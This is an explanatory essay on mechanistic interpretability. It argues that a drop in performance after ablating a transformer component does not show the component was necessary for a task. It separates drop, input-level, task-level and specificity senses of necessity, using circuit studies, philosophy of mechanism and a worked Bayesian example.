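# Why a performance drop after ablation does not show that a component was necessary for the task

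## What an ablation does and what "necessary" can mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs. In an ablation, one of its standard experiments, researchers disable one part of the network and measure how much worse it then does on some task. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the usual reasoning for attention heads, one kind of part. Researchers remove a head, measure the change in performance, and infer from the change that the task needs the head.

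A performance drop after ablation does not show that the disabled component was necessary for the task. The component may serve nearly every task the network can do. The value that researchers put in its place may cause the damage. Or the network, or a retrained copy of it, may have another route to the same answer. How much each possibility matters depends on what an ablation changes inside the network and on what people mean by "necessary".

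### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Inside the model, each token has a long vector of numbers. This vector starts as an embedding, which represents the token, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because it does no computing of its own and layers affect each other only through it.

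Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head takes information from the stream at one token's position and adds it to the stream at another's. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, the neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and adds the result back to the stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream at any layer as a sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLP blocks up to that layer, leaving aside a rescaling step.

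Because the stream is a sum, researchers can remove one term and leave the rest of the network in place. A "component" here is any part they can intervene on in this way: a head, an MLP block, a single neuron or weight, or a direction in the space of activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs). The choice of unit greatly affects how many components there are to search. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models that each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. A circuit is a small subset of such components, with the connections between them, that researchers consider responsible for a task.

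### One ablation, step by step

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, correctly completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". Interpretability researchers often use prompts of this form, and they call the task indirect object identification. Suppose a researcher suspects that one particular head matters for it.

She first runs the intact model on a set of such prompts and records a score, such as the share of correct answers or the probability of the right name. Then she runs the same prompts again, but replaces the chosen head's output with another value. Everything upstream of the head is the same as in the first run. The later heads and blocks have the same weights but receive an altered stream, so their outputs change too, sometimes in a way that restores part of what the ablation removed. Finally, she compares the two scores.

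The difference therefore reflects both the missing term and whatever the later layers did in response. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write it as the loss of the ablated model minus the loss of the intact one, where loss is a number that rises as predictions get worse. They measure loss against the intact model's predictions. Many other researchers use the correct answers instead, which measures something slightly different because a component can pull the model towards its usual mistakes.

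The replacement value should carry no information about the prompt at hand. Researchers use several:

- Zero ablation puts zeros in place of the component's output.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt, drawn at random.
- Optimal ablation uses the one constant that hurts performance least, which Li and Janson find by numerical search.

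Different replacement values can produce very different scores for the same component, because a replacement can add misleading information to the input of later layers as well as remove information from it.

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives an example. Quirke tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on adding and subtracting clock times. Setting the outputs of five attention heads to zero at every token position lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, to about 15 per cent of its former probability. The largest fall on any other kind of prompt was 0.486 nats, which leaves about 62 per cent. Some gap was to be expected, because Quirke had selected the heads for damaging one kind of prompt more than the others.

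Any ablation is likely to do some harm, whatever the component does. Careful researchers therefore also ablate the same number and kind of randomly chosen components, as a control, and measure how far the score falls. Li and Subramani match their random sets to the circuit in size and in the mix of heads and MLP blocks.

Researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations, to find a direction in activation space, and then delete that direction from the running model. Ablation is guaranteed to remove the component, but not the information it carried. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that the same property may still be readable from the directions that are left. If it is, a fall in accuracy reflects the disruption of one format for the property and does not establish that the model needed the property itself.

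### Breaking a behaviour and restoring it

Setting a component's output to zero removes everything it carried, including the prompt's language, topic and grammar as well as the fact in question. Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's output with the saved value, and measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

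Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the test identifies components that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead identify components that deal with language. Patching misses components that behave the same way on both prompts, however much the model relies on them.

Patching can run in either direction between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version of it. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the behaviour comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of what is necessary to maintain the behaviour and denoising as a test of what is sufficient to restore it, and neither result implies the other.

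Their illustration uses two components, A and B, that feed a third, C. If C works only when both A and B do, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone restores nothing, because B is still corrupted. If C works when either A or B does, denoising A alone restores the behaviour, while noising A alone has no effect, because B still supplies what C requires. A researcher who only noised the components one at a time in this second case would conclude that neither A nor B mattered.

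Restoring a behaviour can also mislead, because a late component's clean output already contains the results of earlier clean computation. Patching in that output may repair the behaviour even though the model ordinarily depends on several earlier components to produce it. In Quirke's time-arithmetic case, the repair at least shows at which positions a head's output matters. Restoring the leading head's normal output at the prompt positions undid 82 per cent of the ablation damage, compared with 6 per cent at the answer positions.

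Researchers use stronger labels for some of these tests than for others. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying the models that score AI outputs during training, lists noising under "necessity" and denoising under "sufficiency", but lists zero ablation only under "component-removal effect". The more modest label seems right for noising too, unless researchers first define "necessity".

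### Four claims behind one word

Researchers use "necessary" so loosely that its definitions can conflict within a single work. In their discussion of circuits, Barez and colleagues call a circuit causally necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour. In their mathematical appendix, they call a component necessary if the behaviour disappears without it. If ablating a component lowers a model's accuracy from 90 to 70 per cent, the component is necessary by the first definition but not by the second.

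Other researchers add conditions to the definition of necessity. Li and Subramani define it as the accuracy after ablating a matched random set minus the accuracy after ablating the circuit, all divided by the intact model's accuracy. A circuit whose removal greatly reduces accuracy therefore scores zero if ablating the random set reduces it equally. Quirke looks for heads whose removal *selectively* damages performance on one kind of prompt, and also calls this necessity.

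Suppose someone cuts the power to an office building, and its payroll office stops work. "Payroll needs the power supply" could then mean any of the following.

Saying that power is necessary for payroll could mean that payroll gets less done with the power off than with it on. In this drop sense, which is common in circuit research, a component is necessary if ablating it lowers performance. The claim concerns an average over many payslips or prompts, and an ablation measures it directly.

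Calling the power necessary could also mean that a particular payslip, which went out last Friday, would not have gone out if the power had been off. The counterpart in a model is input-level necessity, which means that the model answers a given prompt correctly but would have got it wrong without the component. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, insist on distinguishing this from an average effect. They draw on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, in which evidence about what an intervention does across a set of cases is not enough by itself to establish what would have happened in one of them.

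If accuracy on 100 prompts falls from 90% to 70% after an ablation, at least 20 answers went from right to wrong, but the total does not show which ones. It could also have been 30, with 10 others going from wrong to right. A researcher can check the prompts one by one, since a network run twice on the same prompt under the same settings repeats the same computation. This identifies the changed answers for one replacement value, but it does not determine what the model "without the component" should look like or which other parts the comparison should hold fixed. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching gives the right counterfactual answer.

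This ambiguity is common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The figure depends on how they mapped verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to causal claims, and they present it as a sign that the vocabulary is unsettled, not that the findings are unreliable.

A much stronger claim is that nobody could run payroll in that building without mains power. This would be false if the building had a diesel generator, or if the clerks could learn to keep paper ledgers and write cheques by hand. The corresponding claim about a network is task-level necessity, which means that no version of the model, even one that compensated or was retrained, could do the task without the component. An ablation tests only one version, the existing weights with one output replaced. Even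 optimal ablation, which looks for the best score the model can reach without the component, leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Removing a component that is necessary at the task level must lower performance, but performance can also fall when another version of the model could do the task without that component.

Finally, the remark could mean that the power supply serves payroll in particular. That claim is false if the legal department and the canteen also lost power. In a model, specificity means that ablating a component hurts performance on the task much more than on other tasks, so establishing it requires measuring other tasks too.

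Researchers also compute specificity in different ways. Quirke subtracts the largest damage on any other kind of prompt from the damage on the target, which gives 1.389 nats for the clock-time heads. Barez and colleagues divide a component's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on all the behaviours tested. Both numbers depend on which other tasks the researcher included, and testing only one other task is a weaker check than testing a wide range.

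### Why broad damage does not refute necessity

Specificity and necessity are independent. The power supply is necessary for payroll, perhaps even at the task level if the building has no room for a generator, but it is not specific to payroll. When the payroll office's own printer breaks, the damage is specific to payroll because only payslips run late. The printer is still not necessary for getting payroll done, since the clerks can use the one across the hall.

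Any component that passes a specificity test is by definition also necessary in the drop sense, because an ablation that hurts payroll more than other work must hurt payroll. This is the one overlap between the definitions. The component may still fail the input-level test on many prompts, and the task-level test altogether.

Broad damage is therefore not an argument against necessity. Suppose a critic repeats the ablation from the Mary and John example and finds that translation and arithmetic collapse too. This result does not show that the model can pick the right name without that head, but the reason the score fell is still unclear. The head may do something that bears on names, or it may keep the residual stream in a state that every later computation relies on, and the original measurement would look the same either way. Li and Subramani point out that a component in a circuit may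 be critical for one task only because it is critical for all of them, in which case we learn little from ablating it about how the model does that one task.

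## The case for reading a performance drop as necessity

Ablation became popular partly because simply looking inside models had misled people. Kadem and Zheng trace this history for attention heads. Early studies plotted attention weights, the numbers that set how much a head draws from each token, and took a large weight to mean that the token mattered to the answer. Later experiments undermined this assumption by showing that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. Removing the tokens with the largest weights often changed the output little, and removing tokens with small weights sometimes ruined it.

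Probes have a similar weakness. A probe might read sentence length from a model's activations even if no later layer uses it. Barez and colleagues note more generally that information a researcher can decode need not play any causal role in the prediction.

In an observational study, an attention head's activity and a right answer might both result from some earlier computation. Ablation removes this doubt because the researcher sets the component's output herself. The prompts and weights stay the same, so the replacement must have caused the drop. A medical trial needs many patients and random assignment to approximate this comparison, but a researcher with a neural network can make it exactly, on a single prompt, as often as she likes.

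Defenders can add that they are studying the trained network itself. An engineer who wants to shrink a model by deleting heads needs to know which deletions hurt that model with its current weights. Kadem and Zheng credit head ablation with making such compression practical. They cite work on BERT, an early Google language model, in which most of the 144 heads contributed very little. The finding that a model fails without certain heads is true and useful to the engineer, who often doesn't need to know what a retrained model could do without them.

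### How circuit evaluation came to include necessity

Suppose someone claims that 30 components of GPT-2 small handle the Mary and John prompts. Researchers have developed several criteria for judging such a claim, and most rely on ablation.

Faithfulness usually means that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a program by reinforcement learning to find circuits in GPT-2 small, and scored them with the formula

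f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The numerator is the divergence between the circuit's next-token predictions and the full model's. The denominator is the same divergence after every connection in the model is cut, meaning overwritten with its value on a corrupted prompt. A circuit that matches the full model exactly scores 1, and an empty circuit scores 0.

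Comprehensiveness is the reverse test, in which the researcher ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running. Kadem and Zheng say that removing the components an explanation identifies as important should substantially degrade performance. Researchers usually have this test in mind when they call a circuit necessary. Barez and colleagues turn it into a necessity score, 1 minus the ratio of ablated to intact performance. If accuracy falls from 90 to 70 per cent, the score is about 0.22, and if it falls to zero, the score is 1. They take a high score to show that the circuit is necessary, but don't specify how high it must be.

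Completeness concerns what a circuit leaves out. One measure that Barez and colleagues propose is the share of prompts on which ablating the circuit has an effect above a chosen threshold. Ablating a circuit could have a large average effect and the circuit could still score poorly on this measure, if all the damage fell on a few prompts.

The choice of ablation also affects how complete a circuit looks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe a task in which a model must remember whether a Python variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them never disturbs the part of the circuit that copies the name. They prefer mean ablation partly because it does disturb that part.

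Finally, minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary components. Khadka measures it by counting connections. Comprehensiveness is not enough without minimality, because a large set of components can pass the removal test even if most of them contribute nothing. For predicting gendered pronouns, Khadka's trained program returned a circuit of 628 connections whose removal destroyed the behaviour. An older search method, run on the same graph, found a circuit of 67 connections that still scored 0.94 for faithfulness. Most of the 628 connections may therefore be unnecessary, which the removal test alone would not have shown.

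Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned criteria of this kind into statistical tests. Their strict removal test requires the model's output without the circuit to be statistically independent of the intact model's output. A weaker test, for what they call partial necessity, requires only that removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. Circuits they had hard-coded into synthetic models met the ideal criteria, while circuits discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

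### What recent papers claim on the strength of a drop

Barez and colleagues count a circuit as causally necessary if ablating it degrades performance at all. They observe that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Other recent work goes further in both its evidence and its wording.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models predict whether a sentence will continue with a person or a thing, using pairs such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". A model should favour words like "officer" after the first and inanimate causes after the second. They measured this preference by taking the average logit (the raw score a model gives a token before converting it to a probability) over several hundred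 nouns for people and subtracting the average over several hundred nouns for things.

Punzo and colleagues ranked the connections between components in four models by estimated importance. In one model, 1.74 per cent of the connections were enough to reproduce at least 85 per cent of the preference; in the others, it took between 7 and 13 per cent. They then ablated only the 20 highest-ranked connections, replacing each one's activity with its value on the other prompt of the pair. On a scale where 1 is the intact model's preference and 0 is its preference on the other prompt, the score fell to between 0.014 and 0.056. They conclude that the circuits contain a "compact necessary core".

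Their controls are better than most. They ablated successive groups of 20 connections from rank 21 to rank 200, then 100 random groups of 20 from the same range. The most damaging of these ablations still left a score of 0.583. They also deleted the original 20 connections and searched the rest of the network for a backup circuit. The best one they found scored 0.056, which they present as further support for the claim that the connections are "genuinely necessary for the task in these runs".

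The backup search is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Deleting the 20 connections from the graph amounts to ablating them, and the ablated model already failed with all its other connections available. A subset of those connections was unlikely to do much better. In three of the four models, the best backup scored within about 0.002 of the ablated model. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that finding a backup mechanism might require a different objective or a much larger set of connections.

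Khadka includes necessity in a set of checks meant to show that a circuit is genuine and not an artefact of the reward used to train the program. Removing the circuit should make the behaviour collapse, "confirming the circuit is load-bearing rather than incidental". For seven behaviours that were not used to train the program, faithfulness after removal was between −0.05 and 0.04. Cutting the 480 to 1,175 connections in a circuit therefore moved the predictions about as far from normal as cutting all of the model's roughly 32,000 connections would.

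Khadka also reports a check called specificity, but uses the word differently. The check keeps a random set of connections of the same size and confirms that it cannot reproduce the behaviour. It does not test other tasks or measure how much damage *removing* a random set of that size would do, which a reader needs to know to judge the collapse. Punzo and colleagues made that comparison and found that removing random connections did far less harm.

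Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the model's error below a target when all other nodes were fixed at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. When they instead ablated the few nodes in each circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance collapsed, and they describe the circuits as "not only sufficient but necessary".

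This second step is useful because a circuit that performs well on its own might not be the one the model ordinarily uses. If deleting it had not reduced the full model's performance, the researchers would have had good reason to doubt that they had found the working mechanism. The drop is evidence for their hypothesis because the test could have counted against it.

### The inference in steps

Put as an argument, the standard reading goes like this:

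1. The intact model does the task well.
2. With the component's output replaced, the model does the task much worse.
3. The replacement is the only change that the researcher made.
4. *Hidden premise:* nothing other than the loss of a computation for this task explains the drop.
5. Therefore the model needs that component's computation to do the task.

The experiment supplies the first three lines, which show that the replacement caused the drop but not why. The explanation comes from the hidden premise, which an ablation on one task cannot test.

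The premise is open to question in the animacy experiment. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the verb, so overwriting a connection that carries the verb into the network gives later layers information about the wrong verb. Punzo and colleagues found that the connection from the input to the first MLP block ranked among the most important, and that this block contributed little directly to the choice between people and things. They suggest that it prepares or routes information about the verb. If so, the model would probably also rely on it to identify the sentence's tense or topic. They showed through comparisons that these 20 connections matter more than others for this task, but they did not test unrelated tasks. The core could therefore be a mechanism for animacy or the route by which any information about verbs enters the network.

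The replacement value raises another doubt. Gao and colleagues concede that mean ablation can put a model into an unusual state, but argue that such a state will harm performance much more often than help it. This is reassuring when testing whether a circuit works alone, since any extra harm counts against the circuit. But when the circuit itself is ablated to test whether it is necessary, extra harm makes it look more necessary than it is.

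Even if the hidden premise holds, the conclusion falls short of task-level necessity.

### "Necessary" as a term of art

A defender may reply that "necessary" is a technical term in circuit research, meaning only that performance drops when the component is ablated. Barez and colleagues define it that way in print. On this definition, the conclusion follows from the first two lines without a hidden premise. Physicists also give "work" a technical meaning, which excludes holding a heavy box still, and nobody accuses them of a fallacy.

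The reply works for any paper that claims only what it measured. If "the circuit is necessary" is shorthand for "the score fell from 0.9 to 0.1", a critic can object only to the choice of word. But researchers seldom want the drop for its own sake. They want to explain how the model does the task, or to change how it does it, and for those purposes they tend to go back to the ordinary meaning of "necessary".

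Some of the wording above suggests that it already has. Under the technical definition, a measured drop is enough to establish necessity, so there would be no reason to look for a backup circuit before calling the connections "genuinely" necessary. Punzo and colleagues looked for one because they cared whether the model had another way to do the task. Khadka's contrast between "load-bearing" and "incidental" is likewise about why the behaviour collapsed, which can't be determined from the size of the drop.

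A performance drop can make a redundant component look indispensable to an explanation. Gao and colleagues examined a circuit that decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. Attention layers 2 and 3 both write to a channel in this circuit that records how deeply nested the current list is. Setting layer 3's contribution to zero raised the model's general prediction error by 0.004 nats per token, so the contribution was necessary in the sense that removing it hurt performance. Replacing it with a rescaled copy of layer 2's contribution raised the error by only 0.0007. Gao and colleagues judged layer 3 redundant at that point and left it out of their simplified account of the circuit. They were right to, because the information was already available from layer 2. Anyone who had stopped at the zero ablation and taken "necessary" in its usual sense would have given layer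 3 an indispensable role in the explanation.

In the same study, Gao and colleagues found that the model averages a bracket signal over all the preceding text, and they used this to predict two mistakes. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a flat list with two brackets. A very long nested list should dilute the signal and make the model close the list with only one. Both inputs caused the predicted mistakes in the full model, and the second also did so in ordinary models of similar ability. These results strongly support the explanation, but the predictions came from tracing what each part computes. Knowing only that performance collapses without the circuit would not have led to either prediction.

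The animacy study is less favourable to broad explanatory claims. Punzo and colleagues ran their full circuits without the rest of the model and changed both the sentences and the expected answers, using named people and things in place of common nouns. The circuits chose correctly in between 5 and 52 per cent of cases, while the full models managed 84 to 94 per cent. "Necessary for animacy" would be a poor summary of what the original ablation showed. Punzo and colleagues themselves call the circuits task-relative and deny that they have found *the* circuit for animacy.

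Editing a model has different requirements. Kadem and Zheng point to work that suppresses toxic output by intervening on selected attention heads. Suppose an engineer finds heads whose ablation sharply reduces toxic replies, and deletes them. Because the heads are necessary in the drop sense, she can expect toxic replies to become rarer on prompts like those she tested. But she doesn't know whether the model can still discuss medicine or translate a crime report, or whether the toxicity will return if someone trains the model further.

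Changing a behaviour is harder than removing it. Gao and colleagues linked a sparse model to an ordinary one by training maps between their activations. They chose a channel in the sparse model that tracked whether a string had opened with a single or a double quotation mark, shifted it towards the single-quote value, and used the maps to apply the change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker when they made a similar edit to a channel that tracked whether a line of code should end in a colon.

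This is about the best evidence that defining necessity by a performance drop is useful for editing, because Gao and colleagues chose the channels partly by ablation. But they also required each channel to encode the feature they wanted to change. Ablation would just as readily have flagged a channel that only kept the signal at a workable scale, and editing that channel would probably not have turned a double quote into a single one.

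Biologists often make a similar inference when they call a neuron "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour because silencing it abolishes the behaviour and stimulating it produces the behaviour. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary*, object that the phrase gives the two experiments the authority of formal logic, though they do not fit together in the way the logic requires. In logic, a condition that is necessary and sufficient for an outcome holds exactly when the outcome does. Silencing and stimulating a neuron are different interventions, each made with the rest of the animal in place, and they do not establish that equivalence.

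They thought this usage had done harm, in part by discrediting command neurons, cells thought to trigger a whole behaviour. Researchers had held these cells to a logical standard that the experiments could not properly test. The equivalent in interpretability would be to dismiss a head because the model still performs well without it, when another head has taken over its function.

Yoshihara and Yoshihara suggest "indispensable and inducing" as a replacement, but would prefer that researchers state the limits of what each experiment shows. The second suggestion is better because "indispensable", like "necessary", implies that nothing else could do the job. "Ablating these 20 connections removed nearly all of the model's preference for people over things on this kind of sentence" is longer than either term, but a reader who wants to explain or edit the model can tell from it which experiments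 are still missing.

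## The case for testing other tasks before drawing a conclusion

The British psychologist Richard Gregory said in an interview for Web of Stories that a radio may howl if you remove a part, but that does not make the part a howl suppressor. He thought many neurologists made this mistake. When a patient lost a piece of the brain and developed a symptom, they concluded that the missing piece had been preventing the symptom.

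Gregory first made the argument at a 1958 symposium at the National Physical Laboratory. In the version usually quoted, from about 1961, the missing part is a resistor. He reasoned that removing a part leaves a different machine, in which the remaining parts may behave differently because their environment has changed. The howl is the behaviour of this new machine, and it need not correspond to anything the missing part used to do.

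A radio usually howls because some of an amplifier's output gets back to its input and is amplified again. A resistor that the designer included to keep the amplifier at its proper working voltage may also prevent this. An engineer could work this out from the circuit diagram, but not from the howl alone.

Gregory objected to inferring a part's function from the fault that follows its removal, not to analysing the brain. In the interview he accepts that rough maps of the brain, with vision in one place and planning in another, are broadly correct. In *The brain as an engineering problem* (1961) he criticised the Gestalt psychologists for saying that organisms form special wholes, because he thought this discouraged people from looking further. Interpretability researchers make the same inference he objected to when accuracy on the Mary and John prompts falls and they conclude that the ablated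 head handles names. The inference is probably riskier for them, since almost any disturbance can make a model worse at something.

Suppose the radio's owner was listening to a concert when the resistor came out. He can truthfully say that the concert needed the resistor, in the sense that it sounded worse without it. If he then turns the dial and hears the same howl over the news and the football, he learns that the resistor's role is not specific to music, but he still doesn't know what it does. Testing other tasks therefore answers only part of Gregory's objection, but it takes little extra work, because the researcher already has the ablated model and needs only more prompts.

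### Parts of a mechanism and background conditions

A match needs oxygen to light, but few people would mention oxygen when explaining a fire, rather than the person who struck the match, unless the fire broke out in a chamber that engineers had filled with nitrogen. The philosopher J. L. Mackie used the term "causal field" for the background that an explanation takes for granted, and what belongs to that background depends on the question. Removing the oxygen stops a match from lighting just as removing its head does. Similarly, a performance drop after ablation doesn't show whether the removed part of a brain or a network carries out the task or belongs to the background.

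Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposed a test for telling the two apart in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). He called it mutual manipulability. A part's activity belongs to the mechanism for some behaviour if

1. the part is inside the system that produces the behaviour,
2. some intervention on the part changes the behaviour, and
3. some intervention on the behaviour changes the part's activity.

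The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, passes this test for navigation. Damaging it makes rats worse at navigating a maze, and putting a rat in a maze changes how the cells in its hippocampus fire. An ablation provides the first kind of evidence. To get the second, a researcher has to make the system do the task and observe how the component's activity changes.

In one common memory experiment, volunteers see the first few letters of a word and complete it. Stopping a volunteer's heart would certainly prevent this, but nobody thinks that the heart completes words. Craver's main reason for excluding the heart is that the dependence runs only one way, because a person can complete words without any relevant change in the heart. That reason is not enough on its own, since hearts often beat faster during mental effort. But Craver also pointed out that stopping the heart ends every other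 mental task too, and that no adjustment to the heart would make someone complete "sta" as "stamp" instead of "stand".

In *Constitutive Relevance, Mutual Manipulability, and Fat-Handedness* (2016), Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected to the third condition. Craver had taken his notion of an intervention from the philosopher James Woodward, for whom an intervention on a cause must affect the outcome only through that cause. But a rat's navigating consists partly of what its hippocampus is doing, so anything that changes the navigating also changes some of the underlying parts directly, at the same moment. Nobody can therefore intervene on the whole behaviour in the way Craver's test requires.

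In their reply, *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021), Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich gave up the idea that experimenters intervene on the behaviour as a whole. An experimenter who puts a rat in a maze changes the input to the mechanism and then observes which parts respond. On their revised account, a part belongs to the mechanism if it lies on a causal path between that input and the behaviour, and the two kinds of experiment are evidence that it does.

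With this reply, the test works for rats, but it is less useful for transformers. In a language model, the input is the prompt, the output is a set of probabilities for the next token, and nearly every component lies between them. Changing the prompt alters the output of almost every head and MLP block, and ablating many of these will alter the answer. A component whose output never varied would fail the test, much as the heart does. But suppose one MLP block rescales the residual stream by an amount that depends on the length of the prompt. It would respond to the prompt, and removing it would damage the answer, so it would pass the test for every task the model can do. To rule out components like this, we would have to rely mostly on Craver's other remark, about how widely the damage spreads.

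### A switch and a dial

In *Causation in Biology* (2010), Woodward distinguished two things biologists mean when they call a cause specific. One is that the cause has few kinds of effect. Smoking is unspecific in this sense because it causes heart disease and bronchitis as well as lung cancer. Interpretability researchers test for this kind of specificity when they measure an ablation's effect on other tasks.

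The other meaning concerns how finely a cause controls its effect, which Woodward illustrated with a different radio example. The on/off switch only controls whether the radio plays, while the tuning dial controls which station it plays, so the dial has much more fine-grained influence over what a listener hears. He drew the same contrast between DNA and the enzyme that copies it into RNA. Removing the enzyme stops production of the RNA, but changing the DNA sequence changes which RNA the cell makes.

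Paul Griffiths, Arnaud Pocheville and colleagues quantified this second meaning in *Measuring Causal Specificity* (2015) using mutual information, which here measures how much an observer learns about the effect from knowing how someone set the cause. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A switch can supply at most one bit, and a dial with 16 equally likely settings can supply up to four.

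An ordinary ablation compares only two settings, intact and ablated. Even if accuracy falls to zero, the researcher learns only that the model does much worse with the component ablated. Activation patching allows more settings, because the researcher can replace the component's activation with its activation from different prompts. If patching from a prompt about the Louvre moves the answer to "Paris", and patching from a prompt about Big Ben moves it to "London", the researcher can conclude, without testing a second task, that the component has fine-grained influence over which city the model names.

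A head can therefore have either kind of specificity without the other. It might control very precisely which city the model names and also be essential for translation. Or it might matter only for naming cities, but do no more than keep a signal strong enough for later layers to use.

### Two components with the same score

Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on each of four tasks: choosing the right name in the Mary and John prompts, translating single words, adding two numbers and naming capital cities. Guessing would score close to zero on all four. A researcher studying the first task ablates component X, restores it, and then ablates component Y. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

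| | Names | Translation | Addition | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| X ablated | 45 | 42 | 44 | 43 |
| Y ablated | 45 | 88 | 89 | 87 |

If the researcher measured only the first task, she would call both X and Y necessary for choosing names, because ablating either one halves the score on that task. The remaining columns show that ablating X lowers the scores on all the tasks by about the same amount, while ablating Y has almost no effect on the other tasks.

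A matched random control does not reveal the difference between X and Y. Suppose ablating a random component of the same kind leaves the names task at 88 per cent. X and Y each score (88 − 45)/90, or about 0.48, on the necessity measure that Li and Subramani use. The control shows that both matter more to the names task than a typical component does, but a component that every task relies on will easily pass it too.

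The specificity measures described earlier distinguish X from Y. Quirke's subtraction gives −3 points for X (45 − 48) and 42 for Y (45 − 3). On the ratio that Barez and colleagues use, X scores 0.24 (45/186), close to the 0.25 that four equally damaged tasks would produce, and Y scores 0.88 (45/51).

Small differences in such a table may be noise. Li and Subramani measure accuracy on 200 prompts per task that they did not use to find the circuit. With that many prompts, a score of 90 per cent has a standard error of about two points, so Y may have no effect on the other three tasks. The names task could also be the most fragile of the four, in which case many ablations would produce Y's pattern. That explanation would be less likely if ablating a second component lowered accuracy on addition but not on names.

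### How far one drop should change a researcher's mind

Philosophers of statistics have a rule for cases like this, which Ian Hacking named the law of likelihood in *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965). An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Take the hypothesis that a component does something particular to the names task, and the rival hypothesis that it is general-purpose. After a drop on the names task, the ratio is

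P(drop on names | particular to names) / P(drop on names | general-purpose)

If a component of either kind has an 80 per cent chance of causing such a drop, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8, or 1. By Bayes' rule, the researcher should multiply her previous odds between the hypotheses by this ratio, which leaves them unchanged. If she thought beforehand that general-purpose components were three times as common, she should still think this one is three times as likely to be general-purpose.

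The drop is still useful evidence. Suppose a model has 1,000 components, of which 50 are specific to names, 150 are general-purpose and 800 are irrelevant to the names task. Ablating a name-specific or general-purpose component causes a large drop 80% of the time. Ablating an irrelevant one does so 1% of the time, perhaps because the replacement value disrupts a later layer. A researcher who ablates all 1,000 in turn will see a large drop for 40 name-specific components, 120 general-purpose ones and 8 irrelevant ones.

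Before the experiment, a component chosen at random had a 5 per cent chance of being specific to names. If ablating it causes a drop, that chance rises to 40 in 168, or about 24 per cent. The drop raises the chance almost entirely by ruling out irrelevant components, and the remaining general-purpose components still outnumber the task-specific ones by about three to one.

Now she tests the 168 components on translation, addition and capitals, and keeps those whose ablation barely affects any of the three tasks. Suppose that 90 per cent of the components particular to names pass, along with 5 per cent of the general-purpose ones and all 8 of the irrelevant ones. That leaves 36, 6 and 8, or 50 in total. The chance that one of these is particular to names is 72 per cent, and the ratio of name-specific to general-purpose components has gone from 1:3 to 6:1. These figures are invented, and real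 ones would depend on the model and the task. But the order of the results would stay the same under most reasonable changes to the figures, provided that general-purpose components are common and ablating them usually damages the other tasks.

The assumption that ablating either kind of component is equally likely to cause the observed drop could also be wrong. If ablating general-purpose components nearly always reduced accuracy to zero, a fall from 90 to 45 per cent would be some evidence that a component was of the other kind. But a researcher could use the size of the drop this way only if she knew how large the drops from ablating general-purpose components usually are. She or someone else would have had to find that out by ablating components and measuring accuracy on several tasks.

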